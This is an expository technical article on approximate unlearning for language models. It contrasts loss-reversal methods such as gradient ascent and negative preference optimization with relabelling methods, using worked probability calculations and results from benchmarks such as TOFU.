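# Changing the objective or changing the labels: two families of approximate unlearning for language models

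## What approximate unlearning is and where the two families intervene

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose what it learned from particular data. The field began as a response to privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) adds further reasons to use unlearning on large language models, which include removing copyrighted text, outdated facts and dangerous capabilities.

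The surest way to remove the influence of data from a model is to retrain it without that data, but this is expensive. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. Most methods for language models belong to one of two families. Training-pipeline manipulation changes the training objective so that the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text, or edits the weights directly. Data manipulation trains the model in the ordinary way but changes the answers in the training examples, replacing the true answer with a refusal, a random answer or an invented fact.

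### Training and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss.

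Much of the research uses questions and answers. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark built on invented authors, compute the loss over the answer only. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, and a model with weights $w$,

$$\ell(x,w) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the question and answer together and $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $i$-th. The loss on a whole set $S$, written $L(S,w)$, is the average of $\ell$ over its examples.

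Suppose a model has memorized the email address of an invented person, Mira Holt. The prompt is "Tell me the email address of Mira Holt" and the answer is mira.holt@example.org. Suppose also that the address splits into five tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.9. The chance that it produces the whole address is their product, about 24%. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, about 0.29. The prompt's wording follows *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extracted names and private details from the Enron Corporation's emails and turned them into prompt-answer pairs like this one.

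### What the unlearned model should resemble

An unlearning request divides the training data into two sets. The forget set $D_F$ holds the examples whose influence or content the model should lose, here Mira Holt's address. The retain set $D_R$ holds the examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. The original model, which many papers call the target model, is the trained model before unlearning. The retrained model, trained on the retain set alone, is the standard of comparison.

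Producing that standard for a large model is usually too expensive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, points out that requests also keep arriving. If one person asks for deletion and a second asks 31 days later, a 30-day legal limit forces the operator to handle the requests separately. Liu suggests that companies, which periodically train new base models anyway, could handle a batch of requests each time if the law allowed the delay.

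Someone also has to find the data first, and Liu gives the example of locating every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues include this difficulty in their tests by showing the operator only part of the forget set, often 20% or 50%, though the goal is still to remove all of it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors generally have no access to proprietary training data.

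Researchers get around the missing standard by working on a small scale. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) one copy of a ready-made model on all 200, and another on everything except the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten. The first copy serves as the original model and the second as the retrained one. Chen and colleagues did the same with LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model of about three billion weights, using Enron emails as the forget set and news articles as the retain set. This gives a clean comparison, but the model learned the forgotten facts in a few passes of fine-tuning, not during its original training on web text. Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than data from the original training, so these results may make the methods look more effective than they are.

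### Exact and approximate unlearning

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) formally define the difference between exact and approximate unlearning in *Machine Unlearning*. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different sets of weights. Let $P_u$ be the distribution of weights after unlearning, $P_r$ the distribution after retraining, and $K$ a measure of the difference between distributions. Exact unlearning requires $K(P_u, P_r) = 0$, while approximate unlearning only requires $K(P_u, P_r)$ to stay below a tolerable threshold. A weaker version compares the two models' outputs instead of their weights.

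The best-known exact scheme, SISA, divides the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each and pools their predictions. Deleting an example then requires retraining only one of the $N$ models. This gives a strong guarantee that the example's influence is gone, because the other models were never trained on it. But an operator has to adopt SISA before training, so it can't be applied to existing models, and splitting the data loses much of what large models gain from size.

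Most unlearning methods for language models do not meet even the formal definition of approximate unlearning, because nobody calculates the threshold. Liu calls these methods empirical, meaning that they take heuristically chosen training steps from the original model and offer no guarantee about the data. In the language-model literature, "approximate unlearning" usually has this looser meaning of an update intended to approximate the retrained model. Inspecting the weights afterwards cannot prove that unlearning succeeded, because two different data sets can produce the same model. The updates can also reveal what was removed. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs unlearned text from copies of a model saved before and after unlearning.

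### The parts of an unlearning run

An approximate unlearning run is much like any other fine-tuning run. It has prompts, answers, a loss, a set of weights to update and, usually, a second loss that protects the model's other abilities. The two families differ in whether they change the loss or the answers.

| Part of the run | Training-pipeline manipulation | Data manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the forget set | Kept | Kept |
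| Answers | Usually the true ones | **Replaced** |
| Loss on the forget set | **Changed**: reversed, bounded, or computed inside the network | Ordinary cross-entropy |
| Weights updated | All or some layers; a few methods **edit them directly** | Usually all, by ordinary training |
| Retain term | Optional | Optional |

Chen and colleagues define the two families in nearly these terms. Training-pipeline manipulation modifies the training loss or the model's parameters, and data manipulation modifies the training data or their labels. Of the 19 methods they test, 11 belong to the first family and 8 to the second. They found the first family better at withholding private details when the model is asked for them directly. Methods that act only when someone queries the model, such as a prompt instructing it to feign ignorance, do not change the weights and belong to neither family.

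Return to Mira Holt, and take the reversed loss first. The simplest method of this kind, gradient ascent, trains on the true pair of prompt and address but moves the weights so as to raise the loss:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -L(D_F, w).$$

Minimizing this quantity maximizes the ordinary loss. If the loss on the address climbs from 0.29 to 3 per token, the chance of producing all five tokens falls from 24% to $e^{-15}$, roughly one in three million. The formula doesn't specify what the model should print instead, which could be another address, a refusal or nonsense. Researchers call such methods untargeted because they specify only what the model should not answer.

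With a replaced answer, the prompt stays and the address goes. A substitute label takes its place, for instance "I do not know the answer", one of 100 refusals that Maini and colleagues use. Writing $D_F'$ for the forget set with its new answers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L(D_F', w),$$

and training lowers it in the normal way. The refusal becomes more likely. The real address appears nowhere in the calculation, and it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Since the refusal specifies what the model should say, this is a targeted method.

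Gradient ascent trains on the address itself, so the operator must keep the data it has promised to delete until the run is over, whereas training the model to refuse requires only a prompt containing the name. This advantage disappears when the prompt is itself private, as a photograph of a face would be. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, discuss the problem of retaining data due for deletion in the case of relabelled training examples. They judge it manageable because European rules allow up to a month for deletion.

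### Two ways to protect everything else

The weights that store Mira Holt's address also take part in answering other questions, so pushing on them can do damage elsewhere. Most runs therefore add a retain term $R$, a second loss computed on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the protection counts. Two versions of $R$ are common. One is the ordinary loss on retain data,

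$$R_{\text{GD}} = L(D_R, w),$$

which keeps training the model on correct examples while the other term does its work. Papers often mark it with the letters GDR, for gradient descent on the retain set. Maini and colleagues combine it with gradient ascent at $\lambda = 1$ and call the result gradient difference.

The other version, marked KLR, penalizes departures from the original model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

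$$R_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{s \in D_R}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid s_{<i}) \,\|\, p_w(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big),$$

$$\text{with}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $s$ is a text from the retain set, $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's next-token distribution, $p_w$ is that of the model being revised, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary.

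At the first step of a run, the revised model is identical to the original, so the KL term and its gradient are both zero. The KL term affects training only once the model has drifted. The ordinary loss on retain data affects training from the start and can even improve the model on that data. However, it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, whereas the KL term keeps the whole distribution close to the original model's, including its mistakes. The KL term also takes more compute, since the original model has to process each retain text as well.

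Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example, so the compute for a run grows in proportion to the size of the forget set. In their tests, methods that used the retain set did better than those that used only the forget set. They also warn that a suitable retain set will be hard to find outside a benchmark, because no one supplies a list of everything the model should keep.

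Either term can accompany either family. Chen and colleagues pair the KL term only with training-pipeline methods, reasoning that it operates on the loss function. This seems more an experimental design choice than a mathematical limit, because training on replaced answers also has a loss, and a KL penalty can be added to it just as easily. Their comparison therefore doesn't test the KL term with replaced answers.

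### Origins in image classification

Both routes were tested on small image classifiers before they were used on language models. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) compared them as baselines for its own method, which adds noise to the weights. The "negative gradient" baseline trained the model to increase its loss on the forget set. The "random label" baseline gave the images to be forgotten random labels, then fine-tuned the model on the full data set.

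When the task was to forget one whole class out of ten in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, both baselines came close to the retrained model. The retrained model and negative gradient misclassified every image of the missing class, and random labels misclassified 88%. When the task was to forget only a hundred images of a class, both baselines still classified all hundred correctly, while the retrained model got 19% wrong, about what one expects for images it had never seen. Random labels also left the classifier's confidence on forgotten images clustered around chance, unlike that of a model never trained on them, so the attempt to forget could itself reveal which images someone had removed.

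Graves and colleagues then made relabelling a method in its own right, in a paper that contains an early example of each family. They assigned randomly chosen incorrect labels to the sensitive images and retrained for a few iterations to disrupt what the network had learned about them. Their second method records the change in the weights after each training batch and later subtracts the changes from batches containing sensitive data.

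Later surveys drew the line in roughly the same place. Xu and colleagues separate data reorganization, which modifies the training data, from model manipulation, which adjusts the weights, and cite Graves and colleagues under both. They caution that relabelling disrupts only the link between an example and the model's output, and may leave information about the example in the weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, divide approximate methods into data-driven and model-driven ones. *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar division for traditional models but sorts language-model methods by whether they alter parameters.

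Chen and colleagues seem to have coined this pair of names, but the idea behind it is several years older. The names also match the earlier terms only loosely, because data reorganization includes SISA, an exact unlearning method that doesn't involve false answers.

By 2023 these techniques were standard. Entrants in that year's NeurIPS unlearning challenge had to make a face classifier forget part of its training set. According to Liu, they tried gradient ascent, random labels and KL terms on retain data, as well as adding noise to weights or resetting them. On the organizers' scale, the retrained model scored about 0.19, the winning entry 0.12 and plain gradient ascent 0.06.

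Choosing a false label is harder for a language model than for a classifier. A classifier has a short list of classes, but almost any sentence could replace Mira Holt's address. The replacement should match what the retrained model would output, but Liu observes that people often don't know how a retrained language model would behave. It might respond that it doesn't know the address, or confidently guess one from the pattern of other addresses at the same company.

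## How a reversed loss and a replaced label move the model's probabilities

Gradient ascent and relabelling differ in which tokens gain the probability that the forgotten answer loses, and in how long training keeps changing the model. A short calculation for a single next-token prediction shows both differences.

### The change to the logits

A language model's last layer gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, known as a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

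$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if the other logits stay where they are. If the true token is $t$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term contributes $-1$ to the derivative with respect to $z_t$ and nothing to the rest. The second term contributes $e^{z_v}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ to the derivative with respect to each $z_v$, which is just $p_v$ again. Let $e(t)$ be the vector with 1 at token $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss is then

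$$\nabla_z(-\log p_t) = p - e(t).$$

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, build their analysis of fine-tuning on this vector. Ordinary training moves the logits against the gradient, by $e(t) - p$. Gradient ascent moves them along it. Relabelling is ordinary training with a substitute token $s$ in place of the true one. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta z_{\text{ascent}} = \eta\,\big(p - e(t)\big), \qquad \Delta z_{\text{relabel}} = \eta\,\big(e(s) - p\big).$$

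The entries of each vector sum to zero. With $\eta = 1$, ascent lowers the true token's logit by $1 - p_t$ and raises the logit of every other token by that token's probability. Relabelling raises the substitute's logit by $1 - p_s$ and lowers the logit of every other token by that token's probability.

### One step with four tokens

Suppose the prompt is "Mira Holt's office is in", and the model has only four tokens to choose from. It gives 0.70 to "Houston", the true answer, 0.20 to "Texas", 0.08 to "Dallas" and 0.02 to "unknown". The table compares three updates with a step of size 1: ascent on "Houston", training on "unknown" as the substitute, and the average effect of training on one of the three wrong tokens picked at random, which is equivalent to training on the label $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$.

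| | Houston (true) | Texas | Dallas | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Ascent:** change in logit | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Probability after | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Relabelled "unknown":** change in logit | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.08 | +0.98 |
| Probability after | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Random wrong label:** average change in logit | −0.70 | +0.13 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
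| Probability after | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e$ to the power of its logit change, then divided by the sum of all such products. For "Houston" under ascent, the product is $0.70 \times e^{-0.30}$, or 0.519, and the four products add up to 0.870, so the new probability is $0.519 / 0.870$, or 0.60.

Both kinds of relabelling lower the logit of "Houston" more in this first step than ascent does. The true token's logit falls by $p_t$ under relabelling and by $1 - p_t$ under ascent, so ascent starts slowest on the answers that the model has memorized best. If the model gave "Houston" a probability of 0.99, the first step would lower its logit by 0.99 under relabelling and by 0.01 under ascent.

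"Texas" and "Dallas" also become more likely when the label is "unknown", although their logits fall. This happens because the logit of "Houston" falls further, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### Ascent favours the runner-up

Under gradient ascent, "Texas" gains nearly four-fifths of the probability that "Houston" loses. It gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative, not because the loss targets it.

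*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) derives a milder version of this result. It assumes that the ratios among the other tokens' probabilities stay fixed. "Texas" would then receive two-thirds of the probability "Houston" loses, because it started with two-thirds of the probability not assigned to "Houston". The paper concludes that a model made to forget a word will produce a synonym instead. But the exact update changes the ratios, because it raises the logits of likelier tokens by more. After five ascent steps, with the probabilities recomputed after each, "Texas" has a probability of 0.91 and "Houston" 0.02. "Dallas" and "unknown" have fallen below their starting values, to 0.06 and 0.01.

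Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, that an ascent step always lowers the probability of the unwanted label and always raises that of the most probable other label. Among the remaining labels, the more probable ones tend to gain and the less probable ones tend to lose. The effect is worst when the unwanted label is already unlikely. Suppose the four-token model had to forget "unknown" instead, starting from the same probabilities. One ascent step would lower "unknown" from 0.02 to 0.004, but it would also lower the combined probability of "Texas" and "Dallas" by 0.09 and raise "Houston" from 0.70 to 0.81. Most steps in a long ascent run happen in this situation, since the unwanted tokens become unlikely early on.

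The runner-up is often another way of giving the same information. Mira Holt's office is in Texas, so a model that switches from "Houston" to "Texas" has become vaguer without forgetting where she works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested for this on TOFU's invented authors, using a Llama model of about one billion weights. They collected alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the true one. The most probable fifth were the closest in meaning. Early in the ascent run, these answers became more likely while the exact answers became less likely. Their probability fell back only later, as ascent degraded the whole model.

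One example of a disguised answer comes from negative preference optimization, a bounded variant of gradient ascent. The original model answered that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, the model gave that sentence a probability of only 0.06 but still answered that she mainly writes in English.

### When the pushing stops

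Over the five ascent steps, the downward push on the logit of "Houston" is 0.30, 0.40, 0.56, 0.76 and 0.92, growing toward 1 as the token becomes less likely. A sixth step would lower the probability of "Houston" from about 2% to 0.3%, and further steps would keep reducing it. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out, the ordinary loss has no upper limit for ascent to reach.

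Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the excess to a factor of $1/p_t$ in the gradient. Since

$$\nabla \log p_t = \frac{1}{p_t}\,\nabla p_t,$$

tokens that the model has largely forgotten receive ever larger weights. This sounds as though the updates should explode, but they don't at the level of the logits. The derivative of $p_t$ with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which shrinks along with $p_t$, so the product levels off at 1. The factor does its harm by cancelling a natural brake. Without it, the push would be $p_t(1-p_t)$, which fades to nothing as the token is forgotten. Wang and colleagues restore some of this fading by weighting each token's loss by a power of its probability, and negative preference optimization has a weight of its own that fades with forgetting.

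With plain ascent, the operator has to decide when to stop. According to Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, operators usually either fix the number of steps in advance or save many versions of the model and test them afterwards. The second option requires extra storage and repeated evaluation. Another remedy is to add ordinary losses on safe answers, as in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025).

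With relabelling, the upward push on "unknown" shrinks as the probability of "unknown" approaches 1. Over five steps, the push is 0.98, 0.92, 0.75, 0.51 and 0.34. Once the probability is close to 1, the loss is close to zero, its lowest possible value, and further training changes little. Training for too long therefore does less damage than it does with ascent, at least on this one prediction.

The weakness of relabelling is that each step lowers the true answer's logit by only $p_t$, so the steps have less effect on that answer as it becomes less likely. After five steps "unknown" is at 0.75, but "Houston" is still second at 0.11, ahead of "Texas" at 0.08 and "Dallas" at 0.06. More steps of the same size will not change that order. Each step shrinks the gap between the logits of "Houston" and "Texas" by the difference between their probabilities, and this difference reaches zero only when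 the gap does. Training on a single substitute thus raises the substitute above the true answer without moving the true answer below the other wrong answers. A retrained model would not particularly be expected to rank "Houston" above those answers.

### Random labels level out the alternatives

Picking a random wrong label at every step removes that ranking, on average. With $m$ wrong tokens to choose from, the expected loss is

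$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v \neq t}\log p_v,$$

which is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the wrong tokens. It is lowest when the two distributions are equal. In the example, the average push on each wrong token is $\tfrac13 - p_v$, so tokens below one-third rise and tokens above it fall. "Texas" begins ten times as likely as "unknown" and is only about two and a half times as likely after five average steps. By then "Houston" is down to 0.18 and in third place. If the random draw could also pick the true token, the limit would be a quarter for each of the four.

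The updates from random labels cancel only on average. Even once the wrong tokens are equally likely, each new label raises one of them and lowers the others, so the model's probabilities fluctuate around the uniform distribution without settling on it. The labels also have to keep changing, because using one random label for a prompt throughout training is the same as training on any other single substitute.

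*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis, supports this with a small experiment. It trained a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens to predict each token from the one before it, using sequences of random tokens. Ordinary training on these sequences flattened the model's predictions. When the training also included ascent on an equal number of random sequences, the predictions became more peaked.

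For a single prediction, the two kinds of update ought to offset each other. Adding ascent on $t$ to training on $s$ gives

$$\big(p - e(t)\big) + \big(e(s) - p\big) = e(s) - e(t),$$

and the term $p$, which causes the squeezing, disappears. The thesis explains the difference by the preceding text. Two answers to the same question share a prefix only until their first differing token, and from then on the updates apply to different predictions and no longer cancel.

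A real vocabulary is so large that tokens drawn uniformly at random from it don't make a sensible answer. Picking whole answers from a list avoids this, and the model's distribution then approaches the mix of answers in the list, such as the 100 refusals in TOFU.

### Other prompts and later tokens

The calculation so far treats the logits as numbers that training can set freely, but in reality they depend on weights that all prompts share. The thesis works through the simplest case, in which only the last layer changes. The rest of the network turns the prompt into a fixed list of numbers $h$, and the last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix of weights to get the logits. An ascent step on the first prompt changes the logits of another prompt, with numbers $h'$, by

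$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(h \cdot h')\,\big(p - e(t)\big),$$

where $p$ and $t$ still belong to the first prompt. The more similar the two prompts look to the network, the more of the push carries over. A question about where Mira Holt's colleague works is nearly identical to the one about her, so ascent on her prompt will make "Houston" less likely for the colleague too. Relabelling has the same problem, as it makes "unknown" more likely for both.

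For a whole network, Ren and Sutherland give an approximation that holds for small steps:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx A(x')\,K(x',x)\,\Delta z(x).$$

$\Delta z(x)$ is the push calculated for the training prompt $x$, and $K$ measures how much the logits for $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same way. The matrix $A$ converts the result into changes in log-probability. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, training on images of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, uses the same formula to estimate how training on one prompt affects another. It considers only the first token of the response because longer outputs are harder to analyse.

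The two methods also affect later tokens differently. Ascent on Mira Holt's email address lowers the probability of each token in the address given the tokens before it. Training on "I do not know the answer" directly changes the model's predictions after the prompt, after "I", after "I do" and so on. The prediction after "mira.holt" changes only through the shared weights, so someone who supplies the beginning of the address may still get the rest.

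Wang and colleagues measured the spillover from ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget 5% of TOFU's authors. At each of about 60 steps, they compared the direction of the update with the direction that would reduce the loss on other data. The harm on the other data closely followed the forgetting in size and timing, and was greatest between steps 20 and 40. This is roughly what one would expect if ascent keeps pushing strongly on the forget set and part of that push carries over to all similar data.

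It is harder to predict where the probability ends up. Gu and colleagues looked at the first token of models' answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After ascent or negative preference optimization, the models were extremely confident, as the squeezing effect would suggest. But the tokens they favoured were often rare or irrelevant, rather than the plausible runner-up expected from the four-token calculation. Updates for thousands of other predictions change the same weights, and their combined effect can raise the probability of a token that was never a likely answer to the question.

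## Methods that reverse or bound the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so most later methods limit its updates. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the updates as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. Other methods set the strength of the updates from the current model's probabilities alone, or stop them once the true token is no longer the most likely one. These limits reduce the damage to the rest of the model, but they don't determine what the model will answer instead.

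### Gradient ascent on memorized passages

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) brought gradient ascent to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They tried to remove 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights had memorized in their original training by raising the ordinary loss on every token of each passage.

They also proposed two measures for testing whether a passage has been forgotten. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct, given the true text up to that point. Extraction likelihood measures how many ten-token runs in the model's continuation also occur in the real one, when the model is prompted with beginnings of the passage of every possible length. A passage counts as forgotten when both measures are no higher than their averages on text the model has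 never seen.

By this test, ascent worked with little or no loss of ability in the larger models. Some scores rose. In the most extreme case, the model with 1.3 billion weights went from 57.4% to 67.5% on Lambada, a test of linguistic reasoning. Forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, but Jang and colleagues reduced it by splitting the passages into chunks and forgetting one chunk at a time. The difficulty of forgetting also depended heavily on the kind of text, such as code, licences or Wikipedia articles.

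### Gradient difference and the collapse into gibberish

Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with the ordinary loss on retain data, but this doesn't reliably prevent such damage, because the forget term can fall without limit while the retain loss can't fall below zero. The forget term's gradient can also be much larger. If the model gives a retain token a probability of 0.99, a training step of size 1 raises its logit by only 0.01, whereas an ascent step of the same size lowers the logit of a nearly forgotten token by almost 1. The retain term therefore becomes strong only after the model has started to get retain examples wrong. Li and colleagues likewise note that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates.

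Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with a seven-billion-weight Llama-2 model. TOFU's main measure of forgetting, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. The truth ratio is the probability a model assigns to wrong answers relative to the probability it assigns to the true one. Zhang and colleagues treat a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

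When 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, both plain ascent and gradient difference reached their best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. With 5% or 10%, neither method reached a forget quality of 0.05. The best stopping time varied between cases with no clear pattern, so stopping after a fixed number of steps was not a reliable remedy.

A collapsed model can look successful on simpler measures. Li and colleagues found that after gradient ascent, Llama models repeated the word "always" when asked about an invented author's parents, and also when asked which city the Acropolis is in. The probability of the true answer and the word overlap with it were both zero, which are perfect scores if one looks only at the forget set.

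### Negative preference optimization

NPO comes from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues keep only the rejected answer, which here is the one to forget. Let $r$ be the probability of the whole answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model:

$$r = \frac{p_w(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{orig}}(a\mid q)}.$$

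The loss for one example is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

which has a lower limit of zero, reached as $r$ goes to zero. Its gradient is the ascent gradient times a multiplier:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{NPO}} = W(r)\,\nabla\log p_w(a\mid q), \qquad W(r)=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start of a run, $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and the first step is a gradient ascent step. The multiplier $W$ then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate set by $\beta$.

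| Probability relative to the original model ($r$) | $W$ with $\beta = 0.1$ | $W$ with $\beta = 0.5$ | $W$ with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

When an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, NPO's updates still have 77% of their full strength with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 2% with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Results labeled "NPO" can therefore come from updates that weaken by quite different amounts. Li and colleagues tuned $\beta$ over values from 0.05 to 1, and Wang and colleagues settled on 0.5.

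Zhang and colleagues compare gradient ascent with negative preference optimization (NPO) in a simple setting, logistic regression with at least as many weights as forget examples and little overlap between the examples. They prove that the model's distance from its starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

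A calculation with one variable shows why. Let $u$ be the drop in the answer's log-probability, so that $r = e^{-u}$, and suppose that a full-strength step lowers the log-probability by 1. Ascent gives $u = t$ after $t$ steps. With NPO's multiplier, and treating the steps as continuous,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta u}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u + \frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta} = 2t.$$

Suppose the goal is $u = 10$, which makes the answer about 22,000 times less likely. Ascent reaches this in 10 steps. NPO needs about 14 steps with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 11,000 with $\beta = 1$. NPO's progress slows to a logarithmic rate in both cases, but with a small $\beta$ the slowdown begins so late that a run may already have done much of its damage.

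In the 2024 comparison on TOFU, only NPO with a retain term achieved a forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's utility (TOFU's combined score for the abilities the model should retain). Raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality, but raising it further to 5 made forget quality worse. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, which is roughly how a retrained model behaves when it answers fluently but gets the details wrong.

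### SimNPO drops the original model

Because $r$ is a product over all the tokens in an answer, NPO slows down after a smaller drop in each token's probability when the answer is longer. A five-token email address reaches $r = 0.01$ when each token has fallen to about 40% of its original probability, while a fifty-token answer reaches it at about 91%. But NPO also adds up the gradients of all the tokens, so a long answer starts with a larger total gradient.

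Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found that NPO was worse at forgetting short answers. After NPO on 5% of TOFU's authors, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. They attribute this to the comparison with the original model, which can shift unlearning towards answers that were already easy to forget and away from strongly memorized ones. They also note that $W$ is close to 1 for every example early in the run, when NPO behaves like gradient ascent and utility drops fastest.

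Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces $r$ with the typical probability of a single token. If $\ell$ is the average loss per answer token, then $\bar p = e^{-\ell}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With an optional margin parameter left at its usual value of zero, the loss and the gradient multiplier are

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\bar p^{\,\beta}\right), \qquad W_{\text{Sim}} = \frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

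To isolate the effect of length, Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences made from ten distinct symbols. The sequences to be forgotten were in two groups, one with sequences 20 symbols long and the other with sequences 5 symbols long. To forget the short sequences as well as a retrained model would, NPO had to damage performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did. On TOFU, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same utility (0.58).

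These gains have not held up well. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models trained with SimNPO often drift from the original model and lose much of their utility, even with a retain term. Li and colleagues, however, found that SimNPO preserved utility but forgot much less than NPO on 10% of TOFU's authors.

The formula allows for both outcomes. Nothing in SimNPO's forget loss ties the model to the original, so the model can drift. But with the values of $\beta$ that Li and colleagues searched, from 2 to 4.5, the multiplier can also shrink quickly as the loss rises. For example, the average loss per token on Mira Holt's address starts at 0.29. With $\beta = 2.5$, and leaving out the factor $1/|a|$, SimNPO's multiplier starts at 0.66 and falls to 0.001 when the loss reaches 3. NPO's multiplier with $\beta = 0.1$ would still be 0.41 at that loss.

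### Weighting single tokens and hard examples

Both NPO and SimNPO apply one multiplier to a whole answer, although an answer usually mixes private details with ordinary words. Wang and colleagues proposed two methods that work on individual tokens. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies the ascent gradient for a token with probability $p$ by

$$p^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the value they used for forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors, a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a multiplier of 0.77 and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.03. In Mira Holt's address, the unlearning update therefore acts mainly on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. Their token-wise version of NPO instead applies $W$ to each token separately, using the ratio of that token's probability under the current model to its probability under the original model.

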